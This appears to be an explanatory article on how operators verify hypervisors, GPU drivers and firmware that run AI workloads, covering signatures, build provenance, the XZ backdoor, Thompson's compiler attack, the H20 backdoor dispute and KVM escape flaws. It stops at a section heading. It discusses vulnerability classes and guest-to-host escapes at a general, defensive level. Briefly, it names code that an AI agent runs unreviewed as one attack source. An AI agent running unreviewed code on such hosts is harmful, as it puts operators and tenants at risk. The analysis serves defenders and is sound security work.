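# Verifying the hypervisors, drivers and other privileged software that run AI workloads

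## The privileged software under an AI workload

Privileged software is code with enough authority over a machine to read or change the workloads running on it. On a server that trains or runs AI models, this means the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into virtual machines and keeps them apart), the kernel of the machine's own operating system, the part of the GPU driver that runs inside a kernel, and the firmware on the GPU and other devices. Outside vendors write much of this software, and the people who run the machines receive some of it only as binary files.

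Each time a vendor releases a new version of a hypervisor or driver, the operator must decide whether to accept it. Admission is the decision to let a particular version of a component run in a particular role.

Declining a driver update can mean going without new features. AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron Runtime* describe functions, added in the release of 19 October 2026, that move the conversion of number formats from the host's processor to Amazon's own AI chips. A customer who wants them needs version 2.31 or later of the Neuron driver. Operators also can't always update one component alone. When NVIDIA announced in 2022 that it was publishing the source of its Linux kernel modules, it warned that all components of the driver stack have to come from the same release. A security fix to one component therefore arrives with new versions of the others, and the operator has to accept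 them all or go without the fix.

### From the model code down to the firmware

The top layer is the model code, which consists of the training or inference program and the framework it uses. It has no special privilege. It handles the weights, inputs and outputs of its own job, and the operating system prevents it from accessing those of other jobs.

The accelerator vendor's user-space libraries load into the same process as the model code. The best known is NVIDIA's CUDA, which programs use to prepare work for the GPU. A library can read whatever its process can read, so a malicious one could copy the model weights. It would have no more control over the rest of the machine than the model code has.

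The kernel controls the memory of every process and can read or alter any of it. The kernel part of the accelerator driver runs with the same privileges, because Linux does not isolate drivers from the rest of the kernel. A serious mistake in a GPU driver is therefore, for practical purposes, a mistake in the kernel. The driver also manages the GPU's own memory, which may hold data from several processes at once.

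If the workload runs in a virtual machine (the guest), that kernel belongs to the guest, which runs on a host, meaning the physical machine and its own system software. Linux hosts commonly pair KVM with QEMU. AMD's *Getting started with Virtualization* explains that KVM turns the Linux kernel into a hypervisor, and QEMU emulates devices for the guests from user space. QEMU is the virtual machine monitor, or VMM. An ordinary hypervisor can read and change the memory of every guest on the machine. A VMM can access the memory of the guest it serves, because emulating a disk requires copying data in and out of that memory. A flaw in either can allow a guest-to-host escape, in which code inside a virtual machine gains control of the host.

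Whoever administers the host has the same access, and it extends to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the security design of NVIDIA's H100, reports that unless the GPU's confidential mode is on, a host administrator can freely read and change its control registers and memory through address windows that the card opens to the host. The model's weights are stored unencrypted in that memory because the GPU cannot compute with them in encrypted form.

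The lowest layer is firmware, the software that runs on the devices and the mainboard. The processor's boot firmware runs before any hypervisor, and some processor firmware remains more privileged than the hypervisor afterwards. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration, which provides another way to reconfigure the GPU. On the GPU, which holds the model's weights, the vendor's firmware starts the chip and manages its resources.

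Like many devices, a GPU can read and write main memory without going through the processor, so a card with bad firmware could in principle read memory unrelated to its work. Hardware called the IOMMU prevents this by limiting which parts of memory each device can reach. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, it helps devices "behave within the boundaries they've been allotted". The operator has to switch this protection on, and AMD's instructions are to enable the IOMMU in the machine's BIOS and again on the kernel's boot line.

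### The parts of an accelerator driver

NVIDIA's Linux driver has three parts, which run in different places and differ in how much an outsider can inspect.

The user-space libraries, including the CUDA runtime, are closed. Gu and colleagues identified six types of data path between a protected virtual machine and an H100. Where the driver code was open, they added instrumentation and observed what the driver did. For the path that CUDA uses, they recorded both secrecy and integrity as unknown because the runtime and user-mode driver are closed.

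The kernel part consists of five modules, which NVIDIA ships in two forms, one with published source and one proprietary. Both are built from the same underlying code and use the same user-space libraries. NVIDIA recommends the open modules on every GPU that supports them, and they are required for confidential computing and for Blackwell and later GPUs. In *SoK*, a survey for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Wang, Huang and colleagues counted 1.4 million lines in version 575.64.05 of the open modules. Any one server uses less code than that, because the same source supports both data-centre and ordinary GPUs, but the total is still far more than a review team could read closely before each release.

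The published source may also differ from the source of the code that runs. NVIDIA's installer includes precompiled copies of the open modules, so an operator who accepts the default runs NVIDIA's binary. Operators can build the modules from source, but this takes extra steps, and the version must match the rest of the driver.

NVIDIA's GPUs from the Turing generation onwards also run firmware on a built-in GPU System Processor (GSP). According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the GSP takes over initialisation and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the host's processor. The firmware comes as binary files with the driver, which uses it by default. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA's explanation that its resource manager "is split between a host CPU portion" and a portion on the GSP. The open modules therefore let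 an outsider read only the host's portion, while much of the management of the GPU happens in code that only NVIDIA can read. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it, which keeps out forgeries but also means that an operator who finds a fault has to wait for NVIDIA to repair it.

AMD has published more of its stack. Its GPU driver is part of the Linux kernel, and Wang and colleagues counted 5.0 million lines of driver code in version 6.16. They put ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, at about 10 million lines, including compilers. AMD has also published the source of the host driver that shares one GPU among virtual machines. When Tom's Hardware published *AMD releases open-source GIM driver aimed at GPU virtualization*, that driver worked only with the MI300X accelerator. AMD's guide now lists four models, and an operator can install a ready-made package or build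 the driver from source. Reviewers can therefore inspect more of the code, though they also have more to read. Publishing a driver does not by itself make the card's firmware public.

AWS publishes several parts of its Neuron software under the Apache 2.0 licence, including its PyTorch extension and a "kernel library". These kernels are routines that compute on the chip, unrelated to an operating-system kernel. Both parts belong to the workload's side of the stack, so an operator who reads their source learns little about the privileged driver underneath.

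### Four ways to give a workload a GPU

How much of this code each party depends on varies with how the operator allocates the hardware. The three parties are the operator, who runs the machines, the tenant, who runs a workload on them, and the model owner, who holds the rights to the weights. One company may fill all three roles, but they are separate organisations when a cloud customer serves another firm's model.

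The simplest arrangement is a container, a packaged program that shares the host's kernel with everything else on the machine. All the containers on a host call the same GPU kernel module.

With pass-through, the operator gives one virtual machine direct control of a whole GPU. On a Linux host, a general-purpose driver called VFIO binds to the GPU in place of the vendor's driver and gives the guest access to it. The IOMMU lets the GPU access only that guest's memory. The GPU driver then runs inside the guest. According to NVIDIA, this mode bypasses its vGPU manager.

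The vGPU manager is the vendor software on the host that shares one GPU among several virtual machines. NVIDIA installs it at the virtualisation layer, alongside the hypervisor, and supplies a separate driver for each guest. Sharing commonly relies on SR-IOV, a standard that lets one physical card appear as several devices, so that the operator can assign one to each guest and the IOMMU can treat them separately. AMD's design is similar, with a host driver that controls the physical card and the ordinary ROCm driver in each guest.

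The last arrangement pairs a confidential virtual machine with a GPU. The processor protects the virtual machine's memory from the host, its hypervisor and its administrators, and the GPU offers similar protection for its own memory.

| Arrangement | What the operator relies on | What the tenant relies on | What the model owner relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container sharing the host's kernel and driver | Host kernel, the program that starts containers, GPU kernel module, GPU firmware | All of that, the GPU libraries in the container, and the operator's administrators | Everything the tenant relies on, and the tenant |
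| Virtual machine with a GPU passed through | Hypervisor, VMM, host kernel, GPU firmware | All of that, the guest's kernel, GPU driver and libraries, and the operator's administrators | Everything the tenant relies on, and the tenant |
| Shared GPU with a vGPU manager | Hypervisor, VMM, host kernel, vGPU manager, GPU firmware | All of that, the guest's kernel, GPU driver and libraries, and the operator's administrators | Everything the tenant relies on, and the tenant |
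| Confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU | Hypervisor, VMM, host kernel, GPU firmware | For secrecy: the processor's protection code, GPU firmware, and the guest's software, which the model owner may have built. For availability: the whole host | For secrecy of the weights: the same code, and the service that releases the decryption key. For availability: the whole host |

The operator's column is nearly the same for ordinary and confidential pass-through. Encrypting a guest's memory protects the guest from the host but does not protect the host from a hostile guest, so an operator who offers confidential virtual machines has as much reason as before to examine a new hypervisor.

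Pass-through makes the GPU's kernel module mainly the tenant's concern, because a faulty module inside a guest endangers that guest first. It also lets the tenant determine, by choosing a driver version, which GSP firmware the operator's card runs. The firmware comes with the driver, and Gu and colleagues describe how the kernel module loads it into the GPU at start-up. The signature check limits the tenant to firmware that NVIDIA has signed, which may include old releases with known faults. Because the card will later go to another customer, the operator has reason to restrict which driver versions guests may use, even though the guest driver never touches the host's kernel.

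### Trusted for what

A system's trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a stated security property. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not the reliance is wise. What belongs to the TCB depends on the property. The hypervisor beneath a confidential virtual machine can stop the guest at any moment, so it is in the TCB for availability. It is outside the TCB for secrecy, provided that the processor's protection works. It is a central part of the TCB for a third property, that no guest can take over the host.

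NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* applies this to a deployment in which one company's model runs on another's machines. The platform operator is trusted to keep the service available and launch the workload correctly, but not with unencrypted weights, model keys or the contents of running memory. The operator can still cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the virtual machine. NVIDIA lists a malicious guest image from the model provider among the threats that the design leaves open. For a tenant who sends confidential documents to such a service, the secrecy TCB therefore excludes the operator but includes the model owner's software.

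A TCB also depends on which attackers one considers. The attack may come from a tenant who rents a virtual machine to break out of it, or from a program that an AI agent wrote or downloaded and ran without anyone reading it. It may also come from an insider with administrator rights, or through a vendor if an intruder controls its build systems or a government has compelled it to ship altered code.

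For this reason, published TCB sizes are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who already controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, so they leave both out of the TCB. For an H100 paired with an Intel processor, the largest piece of system software they count is Intel's TDX module, which manages confidential virtual machines and has about 35,000 lines. That figure alone makes the system look safer than it is. The guest still contains a kernel and the 1.4-million-line GPU driver, of which only about 9,600 lines exist to support confidential computing, and Gu and colleagues point out that the guest has full privileges to configure the GPU. An attacker who gets into the guest can therefore reconfigure the GPU without defeating the TDX module.

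### What "verified" can mean

A vendor, an auditor and the operator's own engineers may all describe a release as "verified" but mean different things. The word can refer to at least six separate claims.

- The code has a genuine origin: it came from the vendor whose name it carries, and nobody altered it on the way. A digital signature is the usual evidence. Provenance is the fuller record of who wrote the software, from which source and how they built it.
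- The maker is honest. A signature is no help here, since a vendor that has planted a back door, or has received an order to plant one, can sign the result like any other release.
- The code has few flaws that an attacker could exploit. Review and testing can support this, and so can a record of past faults, but none of them shows that the count is zero.
- Someone has proved how it behaves. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a model of the program meets a written specification in every case the proof covers. Whatever the specification omits remains open.
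- Something else confines it. This is a claim about the code's surroundings, and it can hold for software that nobody has examined at all. An IOMMU confines a device whose firmware is secret in this way.
- The operator knows what is running now. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating which software was loaded, lets a remote party check this against a list of approved versions. How good the approved version is remains a separate matter.

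Suppose a small company sells a vGPU manager, and an operator allows release 7.2 onto its servers. The signature is valid, and the hardware report from every server matches the value the company published, so the operator knows whose software it is and exactly which version is running. But the programmer forgot to check the length of requests from guests. Any tenant who finds the mistake can send an oversized request, write into the host's memory and take over the machine.

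The distinction affects what the parties to a real deployment ask of each other. According to NVIDIA, they agree on signed artefacts, measured builds, permitted network paths, logging rules, attestation evidence and the policy for releasing keys, and do not need unrestricted review of one another's proprietary source code. High-assurance deployments may still involve source review or an outside audit, especially where code handles customers' data. NVIDIA has an interest in this division of labour because it sells much of the closed code, but the arrangement is also realistic for a tenant that cannot review a million lines of driver code. Most of the listed items concern origin, confinement and identity at run time, so a party that checks only those items still relies on the vendor's assurance that it is honest and that its code has no serious flaws.

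## Where the code came from and whether its maker can be trusted

Trusting the origin of a GPU driver means accepting three separate claims: that the vendor signed this exact file (authenticity), that the file was built from a particular source by a known process (build provenance), and that the vendor put nothing harmful in it on purpose (good faith).

None of these implies the next. If an intruder slips a change into a vendor's build system, the vendor will sign the altered file as usual, so the file will be authentic but won't match the source code the vendor's programmers wrote. A file can also exactly match source code that contains a backdoor, which is a hidden way past the normal access controls. And a maker acting in good faith can still introduce flaws by accident.

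### How a machine checks a signature

To sign a file, a vendor computes the file's hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It then uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to the file, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

For a Linux kernel module, such as the kernel part of a GPU driver, the process has four steps:

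1. Whoever builds the kernel embeds the public keys that it will trust.
2. Whoever builds the module signs it and attaches the signature to the end of the file.
3. When an administrator loads the module, the kernel separates the signature, looks for the matching public key and recomputes the hash.
4. If everything matches, the kernel loads the module. If the signature is missing or the key is unknown, a kernel set to enforce signatures refuses the module. A permissive kernel loads it anyway and records that it did.

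Many Linux distributions turn enforcement on when the machine starts under Secure Boot, in which the firmware checks the boot loader and the boot loader checks the kernel. Without those earlier checks, an intruder could replace the kernel along with its list of trusted keys.

NVIDIA's GPU module often carries someone else's signature. A distribution may build and sign the module itself, or an operator may build it, sign it with its own key and add that key to the machine's trusted list. Some installation tools compile the module on each server and keep the signing key on the same disk, where an intruder with administrator rights can use it to sign any module. An operator can avoid this by signing on a separate machine.

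Device firmware works the same way, except that the operator doesn't control the keys. The chip maker typically fixes its public key, or a hash of it, in the chip during manufacture. Code in the chip's permanent memory checks each firmware image's signature against that key before running the image. Some chips also store a minimum version number and reject older images, even those with valid signatures.

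### The NVIDIA certificates stolen in 2022

In early 2022 a group called LAPSUS$ broke into NVIDIA and threatened to leak the stolen files unless the company made its GPU drivers open source. The files the group released included two code-signing certificates, which tie a signing key to NVIDIA's name. According to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*, malware signed with the certificates began to appear a day after the leak.

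Both leaked NVIDIA certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) explains that Windows required a trusted timestamp, showing that the driver was signed before the certificate expired, only for certificates issued after 29 July 2015. Both of NVIDIA's predated that cutoff, one by two days. Malware signed with the certificates included Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, and several programs for controlling a computer remotely.

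The authority that issued a certificate can revoke it, but each Windows machine then has to receive the revocation. ThreatDown pointed out that Microsoft might hesitate to distribute it because it could also block genuine NVIDIA drivers. An operator would face the same problem if it had relied on one key to approve years of drivers.

The signatures were cryptographically valid, but NVIDIA had not made the files. This kind of attack is not unusual. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists many groups that have signed malware with valid or stolen certificates.

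Microsoft has since changed which signatures Windows trusts. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) describes an older scheme in which outside certificate authorities issued certificates to driver publishers, who had to protect their own private keys. The scheme gave "zero assurances around the security and compatibility of kernel code", and some of the keys were stolen. Since April 2026, Windows has by default trusted only drivers signed by Microsoft and a list of reputable older ones. Before signing, Microsoft checks the publisher's identity, scans the driver for malware and requires compatibility test results. These checks make theft harder and catch known malware, but a new backdoor from an established vendor could pass all of them.

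The change also does not reach every server at once. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, a machine starts in a trial mode that only records violations. Windows Server enforces the policy after 100 hours of use and two restarts, but any driver that the policy would block resets both counts, so a server that regularly loads such a driver stays in trial mode indefinitely.

An operator can protect itself further by approving individual files instead of everything a vendor signs. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that precompiled binaries for accelerated hardware may contain compromised code, and recommends pinning each dependency to a specific version with a verified hash. A new file signed with a stolen key would then fail the hash check. The check would not catch a file that was already compromised when the operator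 approved it.

### Bills of materials and build records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a piece of software. In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set out the minimum an SBOM should contain: each component's supplier, name, version and identifiers, how the components depend on one another, who wrote the list and when. If someone finds a serious flaw in a compression library, an operator with good SBOMs can search for every driver and hypervisor that contains the library.

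An SBOM is normally the vendor's own statement, and the buyer of a closed binary has few ways to check it. It also describes software only at the level of components. If a vendor had planted a backdoor in its own resource manager, the SBOM would list the resource manager and its correct version number but not the backdoor.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that deals with the build instead. It defines a provenance record, which gives the hash of the finished file and identifies the build platform and the inputs, normally including the exact version of the source. The build levels describe how hard the record is to forge:

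- At level 1 the record exists, but nobody has to sign it.
- At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs the record, so a developer cannot simply write one on a laptop.
- At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps. A developer who controls the build script still cannot forge the record.

Even at level 3, the reader of the record has to trust the build service. The record does not show that the source is good, and the source need not be public. A vendor of closed drivers could publish a level 3 record that points to a private repository. That would help the vendor detect a tampered build, but its customers would learn only that the file was built from source they cannot see.

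### Rebuilding the binary

A reproducible build lets a second party check the record instead of trusting it. The publisher releases the source, the build instructions and a description of the build environment, including the exact compiler version. The second party repeats the build on a different machine and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the published file. If the hashes match, an intruder could have tampered with the build only by compromising both machines in the same way, or by compromising something both builds share.

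Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. Compilers and packaging tools may insert the time, a directory name or a list of files in whatever order the disk returned them. Signatures can also differ. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel's automatic signing creates a new key for each build by default, so two otherwise identical modules will differ until the person comparing them removes the signatures.

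Distrust, a security firm that builds an operating system for protected workloads, argues that the hash in a hardware report of running software is meaningless unless someone can independently work out which source produced it. This is right for customers who don't trust the vendor, but a customer who does can still use the hash to confirm that the server is running the vendor's approved version.

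### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux distributions. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years and became one of its maintainers. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates their releases to late February and 9 March 2024.

Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor in the XZ compression library because logins to his test machines had become slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3 seconds. The SSH login server does not use XZ directly, but several Linux distributions had modified the server to work with another system library that did.

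The attacker put most of the backdoor in the public repository, disguised as damaged compressed test files, but put the line that activated it only in the release archives that distributions download. During a build, that line started a hidden script, which extracted the harmful code from the test files and inserted it into the library. The script ran only on 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux systems, and only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package. Freund thought this last condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

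He had not worked out exactly what the inserted code allowed, but because it ran before a user logged in, he thought it probably gave some form of remote access. On an AI server, an intruder who took over the login service could load a kernel module and use it to read any workload that the kernel can read.

A signature would not have helped. Liguori (2024) wrote in a reply on the same mailing list that the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key. An SBOM would have listed XZ 5.6.1 correctly, but it would have been useful only after Freund's warning, for finding the affected machines.

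Build provenance would have helped more. If a hosted service had generated the release archives directly from the repository, they would not have contained the activating line. The attacker could still have committed the line to the repository, but other developers would have been more likely to notice it there.

Reproducible builds would have helped only if engineers had built from the repository. If engineers at two distributions had both built from the doctored archive, they could have produced identical binaries containing the backdoor and been reassured by the match.

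The more serious failure was one of good faith, because a maintainer with legitimate access had almost certainly planted the code. Freund thought it less likely that someone had broken into the maintainer's computer, because the same person had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. The loss of trust also spread beyond XZ, and Delalande (2024) asked for extra scrutiny of a recent series of Linux kernel patches that involved the same person.

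### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Even if a software maker publishes all its source code and builds only from that repository, users still have to trust the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it recognises the source of the login program and adds a secret password when compiling it. Anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the change, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into any new compiler it builds. The attacker compiles this version once, then restores the clean source. When the compromised compiler compiles that clean source, it produces another compromised compiler, which still adds the password to the login program. No one reading the source of either program will find anything wrong.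 Thompson added that the same trick could work in lower layers, down to the microcode inside a processor, where it would be even harder to find.

David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different origin. Let *s* be the source of the suspect compiler, *A* its existing binary and *T* the second compiler. Write *c(s, X)* for the binary that results when compiler *X* compiles *s*. The tester makes two builds:

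- *B₁ = c(s, T)*
- *B₂ = c(s, B₁)*

The tester then compares *B₂* with *A*. The first build, *B₁*, will normally differ from *A* because the two compilers generate different machine code. But if *A* has no hidden changes, *B₁* and *A* are both translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input. If *A* also originally compiled itself from *s*, and compilation always gives the same result, *B₂* must equal *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's hidden changes, *B₂* will lack them and the comparison will fail.

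The second compiler can be slow, old or full of unrelated faults, as long as it is free of an attack aimed at this particular source. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler containing a deliberate attack, which the method detected.

Wheeler's result shows that a tester with a second compiler can, with some extra work, check whether a compiler matches its source. Publishing source can therefore be useful, although Thompson's argument is sometimes taken to mean that it is pointless. The test will miss a backdoor written openly in the source, or one in hardware that affects every build equally. It also requires the compiler's source, so an outsider cannot use it on a vendor's closed tools.

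### What an operator can check today

These methods apply very unevenly to the parts of a GPU's software.

| Check | Open GPU kernel modules | Closed user-space libraries | Signed GPU firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The kernel checks it at each load, if set to enforce signatures. The signer may be the distribution or the operator | The package manager checks the package at installation. Linux does not normally check the library again at load | The GPU checks the vendor's signature before running the firmware |
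| Bill of materials | The operator can make one from the source | The operator depends on the vendor's list | The operator depends on the vendor's list |
| Build provenance | The operator can build the modules and keep its own SLSA record | Only the vendor can supply a record, and outsiders cannot inspect the source it names | Same as for the libraries |
| Rebuild and compare | Two parties can build from the published source and compare results. Matching the vendor's own binary also requires its exact compiler and settings | Not possible without the source | Not possible without the source |
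| Good faith | Reviewers can read the source | Specialists can study the machine code | Specialists can study the machine code, unless the vendor encrypts it |

For the open modules, an operator largely doesn't need to know how NVIDIA built its binary. The operator can compile the published source on two separate machines, compare the hashes, sign the result with its own key and refuse to load anything else.

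The source is still hard to review, partly because NVIDIA publishes a snapshot with each release, without the history of individual changes. A reviewer can compare one release with the next but can't see who made each change and why, as they can with AMD's driver in the Linux kernel. However carefully the operator builds the modules, they still load NVIDIA's closed firmware into the GPU.

### Why a buyer cannot rule out a backdoor in closed firmware

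The case for doubt about that firmware can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. The firmware has enough authority to do harm. It helps manage a chip that normally holds model weights in unencrypted form.
2. The vendor's signature is equally valid on an image with a backdoor.
3. The buyer cannot rebuild the image. Even if the vendor shows the buyer some source, the buyer has no independent way to confirm that the image came from it.
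4. Testing cannot find a well-hidden trigger. If the backdoor opens only on a secret 128-bit value, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A tester trying a billion values a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.
5. Studying the machine code may miss it too. The code is large, the vendor may encrypt it, and a deliberate weakness can look exactly like a programmer's mistake.

Therefore the buyer cannot rule out a backdoor.

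The fifth premise is the weakest. Skilled analysts reverse-engineer closed firmware and might find a crude backdoor, such as a fixed password. A vendor would have to weigh that risk before planting one. But the risk of discovery doesn't prove that there is no backdoor, so the conclusion still holds.

This conclusion applies to every maker of closed firmware in every country. It also applies, somewhat less strongly, to open firmware, because the buyer still can't see into the chip beneath it. It gives no reason to think that a particular product has a backdoor. To judge that, a buyer needs evidence about what the vendor gains or loses, what governments can require of it, and what investigators have found in its products.

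### The dispute over the H20

China's government raised these questions publicly in 2025. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents. Citing unnamed American experts, the regulator said NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as its legal grounds.

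The regulator also correctly said that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. In May 2025, Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling.

NVIDIA told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that backdoors and kill switches would help hackers and undermine both global digital infrastructure and trust in American technology. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device with built-in official access, in which researchers found basic flaws. NVIDIA did not object to optional GPU monitoring software that the user knew about and controlled.

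The denial did not satisfy Chinese state media. An opinion piece in the People's Daily called on Nvidia to provide "convincing proof of security", Jiang (2025) reported in the South China Morning Post. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* reports that an account called Yuyuan Tantian claimed a hardware backdoor could shut the chips down.

None of these reports describes a technical finding, such as a hidden command or an unexplained network connection. The accusation rested on what NVIDIA might be able to do and what Washington might want. NVIDIA's denial also came without evidence that an outsider could check, and the company would have published much the same statement whether or not the chips had a backdoor. The strongest point in NVIDIA's favor was commercial, since it hoped to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China and the discovery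 of a backdoor would have ended those sales. The People's Daily was asking for something that is out of reach, by the earlier argument about closed firmware, at least without access to the source code and a way to rebuild the binary.

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced monitoring software for data centres. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it could read measurements but not change a GPU's settings. NVIDIA planned to publish the source code of the part that runs on customers' servers. In the announcement, the company repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

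China restricted imports of a more powerful NVIDIA chip, the H200, in January 2026. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) describes the motives as unclear, so the restriction may not reflect a judgment about the chip's security. Observers suggested that the motives included supporting Chinese chip makers and bargaining over trade, as well as security.

In March 2026 a US industry association that includes NVIDIA called the proposed tracking requirements unproven and potentially unworkable. Foster later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him that the company could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays the interview, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.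 The assurance was about what NVIDIA could do in the future, so it does not show that the H20 already contained a tracker.

By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. The same week NVIDIA said that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional a year earlier. The software can locate processors for US government audits.

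NVIDIA has announced Fleet Intelligence and customers know it is there, so it is not a secret backdoor. The Chip Security Act would not allow anyone to disable a chip, and according to Infobae, companies could comply through inspections or sworn statements instead of a signal from the processor. But Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before going online. A chip built to meet that requirement could stop working if someone else withheld the licence.

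These events show how quickly an assurance like NVIDIA's denial can go out of date, though they don't show that the denial was false. A truthful statement about the chips and firmware of August 2025 doesn't cover a later release written under different laws, so an operator has reason to ask again when the software or the law changes.

### What a buyer can do about the doubt

A large customer can ask to inspect the source code, or have the vendor place a copy in escrow with a third party. Escrow mainly protects against the vendor going out of business. Access to the source helps establish the vendor's good faith only if the inspector can also build the firmware and match the result to the signed image. Otherwise the vendor could show clean source and ship something else. Even if they match, inspectors still have to review the source for backdoors.

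Another option, proposed by the firm Distrust, is to run the same service on processors from different makers, so that one compromised design does not determine the outcome. The firm acknowledges that this protects the service's correctness and availability but not secrets held on the compromised processor.

Running a job on chips from two suppliers and comparing the answers makes a false result less likely to pass but a leak more likely. Suppose each supplier has an independent 1% chance of having planted a backdoor. A false result can pass only if both suppliers are dishonest, which has a probability of 0.01%. But both chips hold the weights and either could leak them, so the risk to secrecy rises from 1% to 1.99%. The suppliers may not be independent, since the same government can give orders to both. Comparing answers is also harder for AI workloads because different chips round numbers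 differently. Correct results may not match exactly, and a small manipulation could go undetected within the tolerance.

Legal liability gives the vendor a reason to behave well. A contract can include a warranty that the firmware contains no undisclosed remote access, with damages if the warranty is false. But to collect damages, the buyer has to discover the backdoor and prove that it was deliberate, and the damages may be capped far below the value of a stolen model. A warranty is weakest against a government order, because the vendor may have no lawful way to refuse the order or tell its customers about it.

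An operator can confine privileged software without knowing whether its vendor is honest. Restricting which memory the GPU can access and which network addresses the server can contact gives a backdoor fewer ways to receive commands or send data out. This only partly protects against GPU firmware, which runs on the same chip as the weights and could corrupt or halt a computation without contacting anyone.

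## What known flaws in hypervisors and accelerator drivers show

An honest vendor can ship code that lets a tenant take over the machine. Researchers and vendors record such faults in the CVE catalogue, a public list that gives each one a number, and usually add a severity score from 0 to 10. Recent entries include serious faults in KVM, the Linux kernel around it, VMware's ESXi hypervisor and NVIDIA's GPU software.

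Several of these flaws are use-after-free faults, in which a program releases a piece of memory but keeps a pointer to it, and later reads or writes whatever has taken its place. This often crashes an ordinary program, but in a host's kernel it can give a guest access to memory that belongs to the host or to other guests.

### Januscape and KVM's older memory code

A guest uses its own memory addresses, which the host has to translate into real ones. Modern processors do this in hardware, using tables that KVM maintains. Earlier processors could not, so KVM built "shadow" tables that combined the guest's translations with the host's. The shadow code is still in the kernel. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that most deployments don't use it, but that nested virtualisation, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines, does.

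In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a flaw that had been in this code since August 2010. He named it Januscape (CVE-2026-53359). KVM saves work by reusing an existing page of a shadow table when it can. It checked that the page covered the right address but not that it had the right "role", which includes whether the page maps one large block of memory directly or follows a table that the guest wrote. According to *CVE-2026-53359 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, KVM could then free the page but keep a record pointing to it. Later code would follow that record into freed memory.

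The developers fixed the fault in June 2026 by adding one line that makes KVM compare the role as well as the address (The Hacker News, 2026). A host also needs the May fix for CVE-2026-46113, a closely related fault. That fix dealt with pages whose addresses didn't match but missed the case where only the role was wrong.

According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*, an attacker needs privileged access inside the guest. This requirement offers little protection in a cloud, where customers normally have full control of the virtual machines they rent. Turning off nested virtualisation removes the exposure. Kim's demonstration worked on Intel and AMD processors. His code was public by July, when UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks.

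Researchers found another fault, Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), in the same shadow code, and it also requires nested virtualisation. The security vendor GajShield reports that the public demonstration creates a root-owned file on the host. Root is the administrator account, which has full control of the machine.

Kim also published ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), the first publicly demonstrated escape from KVM on Arm processors. The code that emulates a guest's interrupt controller has a race condition, in which two operations can overlap in an order the programmer did not allow for. *ITScape* dates the affected code to April 2024, so this flaw was only two years old.

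### A security fix that created a new flaw

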